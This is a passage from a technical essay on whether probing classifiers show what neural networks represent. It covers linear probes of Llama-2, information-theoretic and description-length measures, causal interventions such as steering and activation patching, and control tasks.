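average loss(Wh(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε

where h(x) is the list of activations for input x, y(x) is the true value of the feature, and the loss measures how far the prediction is from the truth. A probe can refute this. Lee and colleagues treat use as a separate claim.

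Under this definition, a feature is "linearly represented" if a linear probe can read it well enough to meet a stated threshold. This makes the claim testable, but a critic could accept every such claim and still deny that the network represents anything in a stronger sense.

According to the survey, the proofs that training should produce linear structure apply only to the last layer of a language model, where the next step is linear by design. Yet experiments most often find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. There is no settled explanation for this, so Alain and Bengio's reasoning about the last layer does not by itself justify using a linear probe on other layers.

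### A map inside Llama-2

One of the best-known positive results comes from *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, in which Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) set out to extract a map of the world from Llama-2, a family of language models. They fed the models place names, such as "Caspian Sea", recorded the activations at the end of each name, and fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from those activations. They did the same for the dates of deaths, songs, films, books and news headlines.

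The probes used ridge regression, which chooses the weights W that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Here A holds the activations, Y holds the true coordinates or dates, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. The score, R², is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The table gives results for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters.

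| Names | Number | R², linear probe | R², nonlinear probe | Proximity error | Proximity error, whole group held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
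| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Gurnee and Tegmark found that a nonlinear probe with 256 hidden units hardly did better than a linear one and sometimes did worse. They took this as strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly, or at least that a linear probe can decode them. Asking the model for a place's coordinates before giving its name barely changed the probe's scores, but putting ten random tokens (words or pieces of words) in front of the name lowered them.

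They also explained how the result could mislead. Suppose a network had one unit for each country, which was 1 for places in that country and 0 for everywhere else. A probe could predict latitude by putting a weight of 46 on the unit for France and 36 on the unit for Japan. It would predict the latitude of central France for every French town, but its score for the whole world would still be high. The network would contain only a list of countries, and the probe would have learned where they are from the labels it was trained on.

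To test whether their probes relied on units that indicate a place's country, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out, then used them to predict the locations of places in that country. A probe that relied on such units would have had no data for learning what weight to give the missing country. They measured proximity error, which for each place is the share of all predictions that land closer to its true position than its own prediction does, so guessing gives 0.5. For places in the world, the error more than doubled but stayed far below 0.5. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right position relative to the others but get its absolute location wrong. For places in New York City, with a whole borough left out, the error came close to that of guessing. Probes for dates generalized much better when a century, decade or year was left out.

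Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the models had learned the features explicitly, because units for larger or overlapping regions could produce the same pattern. That seems right for the map. They also found individual neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe's and which tracked location or date fairly well on their own. This answers part of the worry about labels, because nobody had given these neurons any coordinates. It also lends some support to the argument that a linear probe models a part the network could have.

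Later work has extended the result and made it look less unusual. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes can use the activations of models trained on images and text to predict where a photograph was taken, but do much worse on models trained on images alone. Nonlinear probes gave no significant improvement for any model, so the linear probes were not missing location information in the image-only models that a small nonlinear probe could have found.

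Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, returned to the smallest Llama-2 model with a different kind of probe. With an ordinary probe, the researcher chooses the target, such as latitude. Modell's method instead searches for the smooth functions of the coordinates that a weighted sum of the activations can predict best. The activations predict at least one of these functions better than either latitude or longitude, and combinations of the best-predicted functions pick out many individual US states. This fits a little awkwardly with the idea of a map. A probe can read latitude and longitude, but they may not be the coordinates that suit the network best, and a feature that picks out Texas is similar to the country units that Gurnee and Tegmark worried about.

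The most direct challenge comes from *World Properties without World Models* (2026), which reruns several published analyses on static word embeddings. These give each word one fixed list of numbers, computed from the words that appear near it in text. In 2021, Liétard and colleagues had already found that three early language models predicted the coordinates of cities no better than such embeddings did. Gurnee and Tegmark thought that study too small to settle much, but they did not try static embeddings on their own data. *World Properties without World Models* separates the coarse sorting of names into countries or centuries from the finer ordering within them. Better word statistics should improve the sorting, but a map or timeline must also get the ordering right. The paper finds that static embeddings pass the controls that earlier studies used to rule out word associations as the explanation.

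A defender of probing can accept this and say that static embeddings represent geography too. That is consistent, and perhaps less odd than it sounds, since people write about nearby towns together. But it gives up the more exciting reading of the original result, that language models had gone beyond word statistics and built a model of the world. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) suggests a way to distinguish a model of the world from word statistics. It reproduced one of Gurnee and Tegmark's New York scores almost exactly, 0.218 against the published 0.219, and proposes comparing such scores with a floor, the score that a decoder can reach from simpler features alone. The relevant measure is how much of the possible improvement over the floor the probe achieves.

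### Why use the strongest probe?

Gurnee and Tegmark treated the close scores of linear and nonlinear probes as a finding about the network. For *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, by Pimentel and colleagues, which treats probing as a way to estimate mutual information, the better of the two is simply the better estimate, because every probe gives a lower bound. Write T for the label, R for the activations, and H_q(T|R) for the probe's average surprise at the true label, in bits. No probe can be less surprised than the activations allow, so H_q(T|R) is at least H(T|R), and

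I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

Suppose the label has 1 bit of entropy. If a linear probe predicts it with an average surprise of 0.4 bits, the activations carry at least 0.6 bits of information about it. If a larger probe reduces the surprise to 0.1 bits, they carry at least 0.9 bits. Both figures are lower bounds on the same quantity, and the larger probe's is tighter. Pimentel and colleagues therefore reject the distinction Hewitt and Liang designed their control tasks to draw, between a probe that finds the label in the activations and a probe that learns the task.

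Then they follow the argument one step further, and it turns on probing itself. Let S be the sentence that goes into the network. We can split the information that S and R together carry about T in two ways:

I(T; S, R) = I(T; S) + I(T; R | S)  
I(T; S, R) = I(T; R) + I(T; S | R)

The network computes R from S and nothing else. Anyone who has the sentence could compute the activations, so the activations add nothing, and I(T; R | S) is zero. Setting the two lines equal gives

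I(T; S) = I(T; R) + I(T; S | R)

The last term cannot be negative, so the activations carry at most as much information about the label as the sentence does. This is the data-processing inequality, which puzzled Alain and Bengio. If we can recover the sentence from the activations, the last term is zero and the two amounts are equal.

Pimentel and colleagues argue that, in principle, we can nearly always recover all of a sentence's grammatical information from a network's activations. This requires only that no two sentences produce the same activations. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible lists of real numbers, and they point out that even lists drawn at random would have zero probability of coinciding. If we gave each sentence its own random list of numbers, the lists would carry exactly as much information about grammar as the activations of BERT, the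 early language model they studied, so the amount of information depends on English rather than on BERT.

The proof ignores the limited precision of computers, as the paper acknowledges, and some networks do throw information away. If the lamp network had kept only a, even a perfect probe could not have recovered b. So the strongest probe can still be useful when it fails, because failure suggests that the information is gone, but its success is much less informative.

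Yet real probes score differently on different networks, which perfect probes would not do if the networks kept all the information in their input. In Turkish, the best probe that Pimentel and colleagues could train had 0.36 bits of uncertainty left about a word's part of speech when it read BERT's activations, but only 0.23 bits when it read static embeddings. A perfect probe would do at least as well with BERT, because BERT's activations identify the word, and its embedding could then be looked up. The trained probe had to learn to do this from a limited number of examples, and it could not. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers who prefer simple probes have really been interested in how easy the information is to extract, and that they should say so and measure it. Counting the probe's layers does not measure this, because a probe with a single hidden layer can approximate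 any reasonable function if the layer is wide enough.

### Information for a limited reader

Xu and colleagues offered one measure of ease in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). Their motivating example is an encrypted message. It has high mutual information with the sender's plans, because the plans and the key determine it, but an opponent who cannot break the code learns nothing from it. So they define information relative to a family of readers, V:

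I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprise at Y that any reader in V can achieve without seeing X, and H_V(Y|X) is the lowest that any can achieve after seeing X.

For the two lamps, let V be the linear readers that turn a score into a probability, and let Y be whether the lamps differ. With no input, the best reader gives each answer a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 1 bit. Adding a and b as inputs doesn't reduce this loss. A linear score can be right on three of the four rows, but the scores for (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) must have the same sum as the scores for the other two rows. If three rows have the correct scores −s, s and s, the fourth must have a score of 3s in the wrong direction. The loss this adds on the fourth row is at least as large as the total reduction on the other three, so the best reader still gives each answer a probability of 1/2, and the usable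 information is 0 bits. If we add the unit that carries ab, a linear reader can give the right answer on every row with probability as close to 1 as we like, and the usable information rises to 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit in both networks.

Processing can therefore add usable information, although it can never add mutual information. For example, decrypting a message adds usable information, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out. This distinction resolves Alain and Bengio's puzzle about what the layers of a network achieve.

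The definition also covers both sides of the argument about probes, with different choices of V. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information, which Pimentel and colleagues wanted to estimate. If V contains only linear readers, usable information is what a linear probe estimates. Under suitable restrictions it becomes R², the measure that Gurnee and Tegmark reported. Usable information doesn't account for how many examples a reader needs, because it assumes that we can find the best reader in V.

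### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) include the effort of finding the probe in its score. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the activations for a set of words. Only the sender has the labels, and must transmit them in as few bits as possible. If the activations make the labels easy to predict, the message can be short.

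In the version that they call the online code, the labels go out in blocks. The sender transmits the first block with no help from a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and carry on. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations)

where K is the number of possible labels, t₁, t₂ and so on are the points at which the blocks end, and pᵢ is the probability that a probe trained on the first tᵢ examples gives to the true labels of the next block. The sum runs over every block after the first.

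Suppose there are 16 words and 4 possible labels, and the blocks end at words 4, 8 and 16. Encoding a label takes 2 bits without a probe and −log₂ p bits with one, where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct label.

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | nothing | 4 × 2 = 8 bits | 4 × 2 = 8 bits |
| 5 to 8 | first 4 | p = 1/2, 4 × 1 = 4 bits | p = 1/4, 4 × 2 = 8 bits |
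| 9 to 16 | first 8 | p = 0.9, 8 × 0.15 = 1.2 bits | p = 1/2, 8 × 1 = 8 bits |
| Total | | 13.2 bits | 24 bits |

Sending all the labels without a probe would take 32 bits. If probes trained on all 16 words did equally well on new words for both networks, their accuracy would be the same, but the code would still show that the labels were much easier to learn from network A.

Voita and Titov also tried a code in which the sender transmits the probe itself and uses more bits for weights that need more precision. The two codes mostly agreed. This suggests that needing few examples and needing only a small probe are both signs of a strong regularity in the activations.

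They then replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word embeddings with random ones and compared this version with the trained model. The table shows results for the first layer above the embeddings, with the length of the online code in thousands of bits.

| What the probe predicts | Error, trained | Error, random | Code, trained | Code, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 2.2% | 4.3% | 192 | 294 |
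| Type of phrase | 13.6% | 22.4% | 570 | 1,081 |
| Grammatical relation between two words | 6.0% | 9.7% | 74 | 106 |
| Kind of named thing | 5.0% | 6.5% | 27 | 35 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 7.1% | 9.3% | 51 | 65 |

The trained network gives the shorter code on every task, but in this comparison code length separates the trained and random networks no better than error rate does. Across the five tasks, the random network makes 30% to 95% more errors and needs 27% to 90% more bits. For parts of speech, its error rate is nearly double the trained network's (4.3% against 2.2%), while its code is only about 50% longer. Voita and Titov say that accuracy fails to bring out such differences, and these error rates do look close when stated as accuracies of 95.7% and 97.8%.

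Voita and Titov gave each word a random tag and trained a probe to predict it from ELMo's word embeddings. The probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, 96.3% against 93.7%, but the random tags had a longer code length, which is the number of bits needed to send the tags to someone who already has the embeddings. The random tags took 302,000 bits and the real ones 173,000. Code length was also more stable than accuracy. Which of ELMo's two upper layers had the higher accuracy depended on the random seed used to train the probe, while their order by code length stayed the same.

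### Is ease a fact about the network?

Both measures express ease as a number, but that number depends on the reader as well as the network. A linear reader can get b only from the network that stores (a, b), and can get whether the lamps differ only from the one that stores (a, ab). A reader that can only multiply its two inputs gets ab from the first network, which shows whether the lamps differ, and a times ab from the second, which is b. It can't get b from the first network or ab from the second, as the linear reader could. So which network makes b easier to read depends on the reader.

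This is Anderson's construction again, with the probe as the process we are free to change. Later writers on usable information accept that it is relative in this way. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) says that the amount of usable information depends on the representation, what the reader can express, and which patterns the reader favours.

Description length still depends on the choice of probe, even though it penalizes complexity instead of forbidding it. The sender and receiver have to agree beforehand on the kind of probe, its starting weights and how to train it, and a different agreement could give different patterns short descriptions. Voita and Titov got stable results across ten settings, but all ten were small networks with one or two hidden layers, so the results show only that the size of the probe matters little within that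 family of networks.

How easily a property can be read depends on the probe, but it is still a fact about the network, just as it is a fact about sugar that it dissolves in water and not in oil. If one layer of ResNet-50 gives a much lower error than another with the same probe, labels and number of inputs, the difference must lie in the layers. Such comparisons are the most secure results that probing has produced. A score on its own is harder to interpret, and a claim that a network makes a property easy to read is incomplete unless it specifies the probe.

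If the goal is to explain what a network does, the natural choice of reader is the rest of that network. Ease would then be a relation between two parts of the network, and so a fact about the network itself. Neither description length nor usable information quite captures this. Description length includes what a reader must learn from scratch to predict the labels, but the later layers trained alongside the earlier ones and may already have the right weights. The next layer could therefore use a property without further training, even if an outside probe needs ten thousand examples to find it. Usable information for linear readers leaves out the difficulty of learning, but it still describes a reader chosen by the researcher.

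Modell's experiments on Llama-2 show that a probe can read information in activations where that information no longer affects the model's answer. Modell could shift the release year that the model gave by adding a suitable vector to the activations at the end of a song, film or book title. This worked best at layers 8 and 14, depending on the decade of the work, and had no effect from layer 20 of 32 onwards. Yet a linear probe could read the date in those later layers about as well as it could halfway through the network. Perhaps the model had already passed the date on to the point in the text where it would predict the year.

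## The case that a representation must be used by the system

A probe can read a date in layers of Llama-2 where the date no longer affects the answer. Critics of probing would expect this, because researchers train a probe separately from the network, so its weights don't depend on what the network does next. Belinkov calls this disconnect a main limitation of the method, because a probe's score doesn't show whether the network uses the property in its own predictions.

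On this view, a state represents a property only if the system uses the state's information about that property, so decodability is at most a clue. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) credits the philosopher Fred Dretske with distinguishing between carrying information and having a role in a system's processing.

### The decoder's dictum

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, examine the same inference in neuroscience. They use the term "decoder's dictum" for the principle that if researchers can decode information from neural activity, they have strong evidence of what that activity represents. They think the principle is false even under their undemanding definition of a representation, which is any internal state that carries information and has a function in the system because of that information.

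The dictum rests on the argument that neurons could compute the same kind of weighted sum as a linear decoder, so the brain can extract whatever the decoder can. Ritchie and colleagues reject that conclusion because training a decoder finds whichever weighted sum best separates the experimenter's conditions, and the brain may use a different sum or none at all. They argue that linear decoders are also "informationally greedy", like the nonlinear ones that neuroscientists already distrust for being too powerful.

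The best evidence for this view comes from brain areas that scientists already understand well. The primary visual cortex, V1, contains columns of cells that respond to lines of a particular orientation. Functional MRI measures blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue that are still too large to resolve the columns. Yet a decoder can work out from a scan of V1 which orientation a person is looking at. To explain this, researchers have suggested that the blocks sample the columns unevenly, that V1's map of the visual field has a large-scale bias, or that the signal comes from the edges of the stimulus. So V1 does represent the orientation that the decoder recovers, but the decoder may be relying on something the brain doesn't use.

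Motion is a worse case for the dictum. Most cells in area MT+ signal the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1. But when Seymour and colleagues decoded motion from scans, they got 86% accuracy from V1 and 65% from MT+. Ranking the two areas by decoding accuracy would put them in the wrong order. Failure to decode can also mislead. In some face-selective areas of the macaque brain, single neurons strongly signal whose face the animal is seeing, but a decoder applied to scans of those areas could not recover that information.

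Some of this is due to the scanner, and researchers who study artificial networks can record every activation exactly. But their decoders can still succeed with features that the network does not use. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation in which decoding from decimal features succeeded for numbers that the system stored in binary. It worked because a systematic mapping connects the two formats, much like the map f in Anderson's proof.

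### Linking decoding to behaviour

The strongest reply is that whatever reads the representation in the brain produces behaviour, so we can check the decoder against that behaviour. Williams and colleagues scanned people while they judged shapes. They could decode the shape's category both from early visual areas and from the lateral occipital cortex, which is later in the visual pathway. Decoding from the early areas worked whether or not the person answered correctly, but decoding from the lateral occipital cortex worked only on correct trials. This suggests that people's answers depended on the later area. Philiastides and Sajda made a closer comparison using electrical recordings from the scalp, and found no significant difference between the decoder's performance curve and the person's.

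Ritchie and colleagues accept this as evidence but don't consider it sufficient. Activity in V1 can predict whether someone is experiencing a visual illusion, although V1 mainly encodes simple features such as brightness and orientation. V1 activity may predict the illusion only because V1 sends signals to later areas, which put the information into a form that can guide behaviour.

Ritchie and colleagues recommend using a psychological model to predict behaviour from the structure of the activity. For example, a standard theory of perception implies that people respond faster when the evidence is further from the boundary between two answers. Carlson and Ritchie measured how far the brain's response to each picture lay from a linear decoder's boundary, and found that people responded faster when the distance was larger. Because the format of the decoded information predicts behaviour here,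 it is hard to maintain that the format is wrong. Ritchie and colleagues don't claim that such results settle what the brain represents.

The lamp network shows why they are right to be cautious. Its fan runs when the left-lamp unit is positive. Suppose we add a unit that copies the left-lamp unit, including its noise, but has no outgoing connections. A decoder trained on the copy will correctly predict whether the fan runs on every trial, even when noise makes the fan respond wrongly. If the fan also started faster for stronger signals, distance from the decoder's boundary would predict how quickly it started. Yet deleting the copy would not change the fan's behaviour. Correlations with behaviour, however detailed, cannot distinguish a state that the system uses from an idle copy of it. They may be the best evidence available in a human brain, but in an artificial network researchers can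 delete the unit and check whether the behaviour changes.

### Harding's three conditions

Harding explains how to test each of her criteria (information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation) on a language model. She divides the model at a chosen layer, so that the upstream part produces the activations and the downstream part turns them into an output. She also fixes a task and a measure of output quality, which makes representation relative to the task. For example, the same activations might represent parts of speech when the task is to judge grammar but not when it is to judge sentiment.

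The information test is ordinary probing, with a threshold that the probe's average loss has to fall below.

Use is harder to test, because the downstream layers have no single place where the model reads off "noun". Harding therefore treats probes as guesses about how those layers might read the property, and limits them to plausible ones, for instance by requiring them to be linear or no larger than necessary. The researcher then changes the activations so that every successful probe of this kind gives a less certain prediction of the property, while probes for other properties still predict roughly what they did before. If the output gets worse in the way we would expect from losing the property, the model was using it.

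Suppose a model is continuing "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If it uses the subject's grammatical number, removing that information should move both probabilities towards 50%. If the probabilities instead change to 99% for "was" and 1% for "were", the output may be worse for the task, but the model is still treating the subject as singular.

Keeping other properties fixed matters because the same activations carry many of them. An intervention aimed at number might also scramble the information about which noun is the subject, and that could produce the same even split. Nobody can train a probe for every other property, so Harding suggests controlling for those that appear in plausible rival explanations, and comparing the intervention's side effects with those of random changes of the same size.

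To test for misrepresentation, the researcher moves the activations towards the true label and checks whether the output improves. In the "waltzes" example, the researcher adjusts them until every plausible probe classifies the word as a noun. If the model had misrepresented the word as a verb at that layer, it should now give a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

Yetman would drop misrepresentation from the list of criteria. A mostly inaccurate representation can support reliable success on a task, so a representation's accuracy doesn't by itself explain whether the system succeeds or fails. A street map with all its distances wrong can still get a driver to the right house if the streets connect as drawn. That seems a good reason not to expect every misrepresentation to cause an error, but it is a weaker reason to drop the criterion, since the map is still wrong about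 the distances.

### Making a network encode the wrong value

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and has to judge whether the pairs are both matched or both mismatched. The correct answer is "yes" for two different shapes with two different expressions, and "no" for two different shapes with two smiles.

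A simplified version of their example network can do this. The inputs x₁ and x₂ give the kind of each shape (0 or 1), and x₃ and x₄ give their expressions (1 for a smile, 0 for a frown). As before, g replaces negative numbers with zero.

h₁ = g(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = g(x₂ − x₁)  
h₃ = g(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = g(x₄ − x₃)  
p = h₁ + h₂, q = h₃ + h₄  
y = g(p − q) + g(q − p)

p is 1 if the shapes differ and 0 if they match, and q does the same for the faces. The output y is 0 for "yes" and 1 for "no". We then give the network two different shapes and two smiles, and run it again with h₃ forced to 1.

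| | p | h₃ | h₄ | q | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no (correct) |
| h₃ set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes (wrong) |

The pictures are the same in both runs. "Yes" is wrong for two smiles, but it would be right if the faces differed, which is what h₃ and h₄ now encode. We should expect this error if those two units represent whether the faces match.

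A fault can also put a network into such a state. Suppose h₄ is stuck at 0. When a frown comes before a smile, q is 0, as it normally is for matching faces. If the shapes differ, the network answers "no" when it should answer "yes". Setting h₄ to 1 corrects the answer, so by Harding's test the network misrepresented the faces.

Geiger and colleagues raise a difficulty for cases like this. Another description fits the faulty network perfectly: q is 1 if the first face smiles and the second frowns, and 0 otherwise. Under that description, the network's internal state was accurate. To say that it misrepresented the faces, we have to prefer the description that fits less well. There can be good reasons to do so, but they have to come from something other than the fit. For example, the description might be simpler, or a larger system might treat the wrong answers as errors and tend to correct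 them.

### Removal and steering

Harding's tests are ideals, and researchers approximate them with a few standard interventions. *Removal* erases a property from the activations. If a linear probe scores an input by the weighted sum w·h, the researcher replaces h with

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

which makes w·h′ zero for every input, so that the probe has nothing to go on. A new probe might still find the property along another direction. The researcher therefore trains one on the altered activations, removes its direction as well, and repeats until a linear probe can only guess. The network then runs from that layer onwards on what is left.

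Harding points out that a nonlinear reader may still recover the property after this removal, and that the removal can damage other properties. If the probe for grammatical number has weights (1, 0) and the probe for tense has weights (1, 1), removing grammatical number changes the tense score from h₁ + h₂ to h₂. Removing as many random directions provides a useful baseline for comparing the harm.

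*Steering* moves the activations towards a different value of the property. With a linear probe, the researcher adds a multiple of its weights:

h′ = h + αw

Adding αw to h raises the probe's score by α(w·w), and α must be large enough to change the probe's prediction, say from singular to plural. With a nonlinear probe, the researcher picks a target label and repeatedly moves h a small step in the direction that most reduces the probe's loss on that label. If the network uses the property as the probe decodes it, its output should change to match the new value, so in the example above, "are" should become more likely than "is". To limit side effects, Harding proposes a penalty for changing the predictions of probes for other properties.

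### Interchange and distributed alignment search

*Interchange*, also called activation patching, doesn't need a probe. The researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records part of its internal state. The researcher then runs it on another input, the base, and replaces the corresponding values with the recorded ones.

Suppose the base has two different shapes and two smiles, while the source has two matching shapes, a smile and a frown. The network answers "no" to each on its own. If h₃ and h₄ represent whether the faces match, copying them from the source into the base should produce a "yes", because the network would then combine the base's mismatched shapes with the source's mismatched faces. Copying all four hidden units would reproduce the source's "no". A researcher can repeat this for many pairs of inputs and count how often the prediction is right.

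Interchange has the advantage of inserting numbers that the network produces for some input. But it assumes that the source's state is accurate. If the network had misrepresented the source's faces, the researcher would unknowingly insert the wrong value.

The method has to be adapted when no set of units holds the property by itself. Suppose the lamp network stores (a + b)/√2 in one unit and (a − b)/√2 in the other, and the fan depends on their sum, √2·a. Take a base with both lamps on, stored as (√2, 0), and a source with both off, stored as (−√2, 0). Copying the first unit from the source switches off both lamps in the network's internal state, and copying the second changes nothing, so neither copy changes the left lamp alone. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the new coordinates are a and b. We can then copy a from the source and rotate back to get (0, −√2), the state for the left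 lamp off and the right lamp on.

*Distributed alignment search* learns the rotation. It starts with a rotation R, chooses k of the rotated coordinates as the place where the property might be, and builds

h′ = R⁻¹(k coordinates from R·h(source), the rest from R·h(base))

where R⁻¹ turns the axes back. The network runs on h′, and the search compares its output with the output that the hypothesis predicts. It then adjusts R to reduce the mismatch, leaving the network's weights alone. The researcher tests the finished rotation on new pairs. Geiger and colleagues report that a rotation was needed for a network trained on the shapes-and-faces task, because no groups of individual units matched the steps of the proposed algorithm.

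A probe learns its direction from labels, while distributed alignment search learns from how interventions change the output, so its results are more closely tied to what the system uses. But the search also learns the rotation R, so a good result may partly reflect the search's flexibility.

### What would count against use

An experiment can refute the claim that a system uses a representation only if the researcher says in advance which task, which part of the state and what change in the output the claim concerns. The clearest evidence against the claim is a steering or interchange experiment in which the state takes on a new value but the output still follows the old one. This would happen with the lamp network's product unit, because the fan follows the left lamp whatever number we put in the unit. In a removal experiment, the evidence against use would be that removing the property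 harms the outputs no more than removing random directions does, on inputs where the property should matter.

A negative result from removal is weaker evidence, because a system can use a signal and still work without it. Suppose the fan runs when ½a + ½a′ is positive, where a′ is a second copy of the left-lamp signal. The network uses both copies, but the fan still works normally if either one is deleted. To stop the fan, the researcher has to delete both. This is why Harding wants the intervention to work against every plausible probe. She also warns that later layers may compensate for a change, and that altered activations may be so unlike normal ones that the output goes wrong for unrelated reasons. Looking at how the prediction changes layer by layer can help detect both problems.

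Even a clear negative result applies only to the task tested. If the lamp network also had to give a warning when the lamps differed, its output layer could use the product unit directly.

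## Can control tasks separate the network from the probe?

An intervention test usually starts from a guess, often based on a probe, about where a network holds a property. The guess will be poor if the probe did most of the computation needed to predict the property. How much a probe can compute depends on its capacity, the range of input-to-label rules it can learn. A high-capacity probe can overfit its sample, which held-out data will expose. It can also learn the task itself, using information about the input that the activations merely preserve, and then it will do just as well on held-out data.

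For example, when the network stores only the two lamps, a probe with a hidden layer can itself compare a and b on any number of new trials.

### How much can a linear probe fit?

It is tempting to think that a linear probe is too weak to overfit. On a wide layer this is wrong, as we can see from a formula that Thomas Cover published in 1965. Take N points in d dimensions, and give each point one of two labels. There are 2^N ways to do this. Cover counted how many of these labellings a linear probe with no added constant can get completely right:

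C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

Here (n choose k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. The formula holds when the points are in general position, meaning that no d of them lie in a common plane through the origin.

The formula comes from counting how the separable labellings change when one more point is added. Each labelling that the probe could already separate extends to the new point in at least one way, since the dividing plane leaves the point on one side or the other. It extends in both ways exactly when some dividing plane can pass through the new point, because tilting that plane slightly can put the point on either side. Requiring the plane to pass through the point removes one dimension, so C(N, d−1) labellings extend in both ways. This gives C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1), the same rule that generates Pascal's triangle.

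In two dimensions, three points have eight labellings, and a line through the origin can separate 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 of them. With four points, it can separate 8 of 16.

A common layer width for a language model is 4,096 units. If N is 4,096, the sum covers a whole row of Pascal's triangle and comes to 2^4,095. Doubling it gives 2^4,096, so a linear probe can fit every possible labelling, including random ones. If N is 8,192, the sum covers half a row, and the probe can fit half of all labellings. The fraction then falls quickly, and with 9,000 points the probe can fit fewer than one in a million billion.

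Adding a constant to the probe is equivalent to adding one dimension. Real activations may not be in general position, for example if some units copy others. A penalty on large weights also reduces what the probe can fit. But a perfect score on 4,000 training examples from such a layer is still no evidence of what the layer represents.

Held-out data works well for detecting probes that fit their training data but fail on new inputs. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports on 1,272 probes with hidden layers, scoring each by how often the right answer was among its top ten guesses. On the training data, 591 of them scored at least 95%, but 426 of those scored below 50% on inputs that were not in the training data. The ordinary test scores were enough to reveal this failure. Control tasks are meant for probes that pass that test, although the paper says they were designed to catch this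 kind of failure.

### One random tag for each word

Hewitt and Liang built their control task for part-of-speech tagging by giving each distinct word one of the 45 tags at random, in roughly the proportions in which real tags occur. If "dog" got the adverb tag, every occurrence of "dog" counted as an adverb, in both training and test sentences.

No rule connects the words to these tags. Knowing that "dog" is tagged as an adverb does not help predict the tag for "cat", and the network cannot have learned the tags, because Hewitt and Liang made them up after its training. To tag a word correctly, a probe must identify the word from the activations and recall the tag it stored for that word. It can only guess the tags of words absent from its training data. But most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so the memorised tags still work on held-out data. If each occurrence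 of a word had its own random tag, a probe could fit the training set but would do no better than chance on new sentences.

Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

Hewitt and Liang also used a harder task, in which the probe has to find each word's head, the word it depends on grammatically. In "black car", the head of "black" is "car". For the control version, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: its head is always itself, always the first word of the sentence, or always the last. They replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which scores a pair of words by a weighted sum of products of their activations. All the probes used activations from the first layer of ELMo above the word embeddings. The scores are percentages, and some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

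| Probe | Part of speech | Control | Selectivity | Head | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, or bilinear for heads | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

The part-of-speech probes with hidden layers can learn arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so their 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about how ELMo arranges the parts of speech. Even the linear probe memorises a lot. The trade-off between limiting memorisation and keeping accuracy is harder when predicting syntactic heads, because hidden layers do improve accuracy on the real task. A bilinear probe may miss some of what ELMo represents about sentence structure, and it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from recovering that information and how much from the probe's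 extra capacity.

The probes' errors hint at what extra capacity does. Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear probes and ten with one hidden layer, and read through their errors. The hidden-layer probes were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", but they often labelled the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, where the annotators had labelled it singular. Based only on reading through examples, Hewitt and Liang suspect that these probes picked up the signs of a plural and the signs of a name separately, and combined them. If so, the probe computed a combination that the network may never have computed, as in the example of the two lamps.

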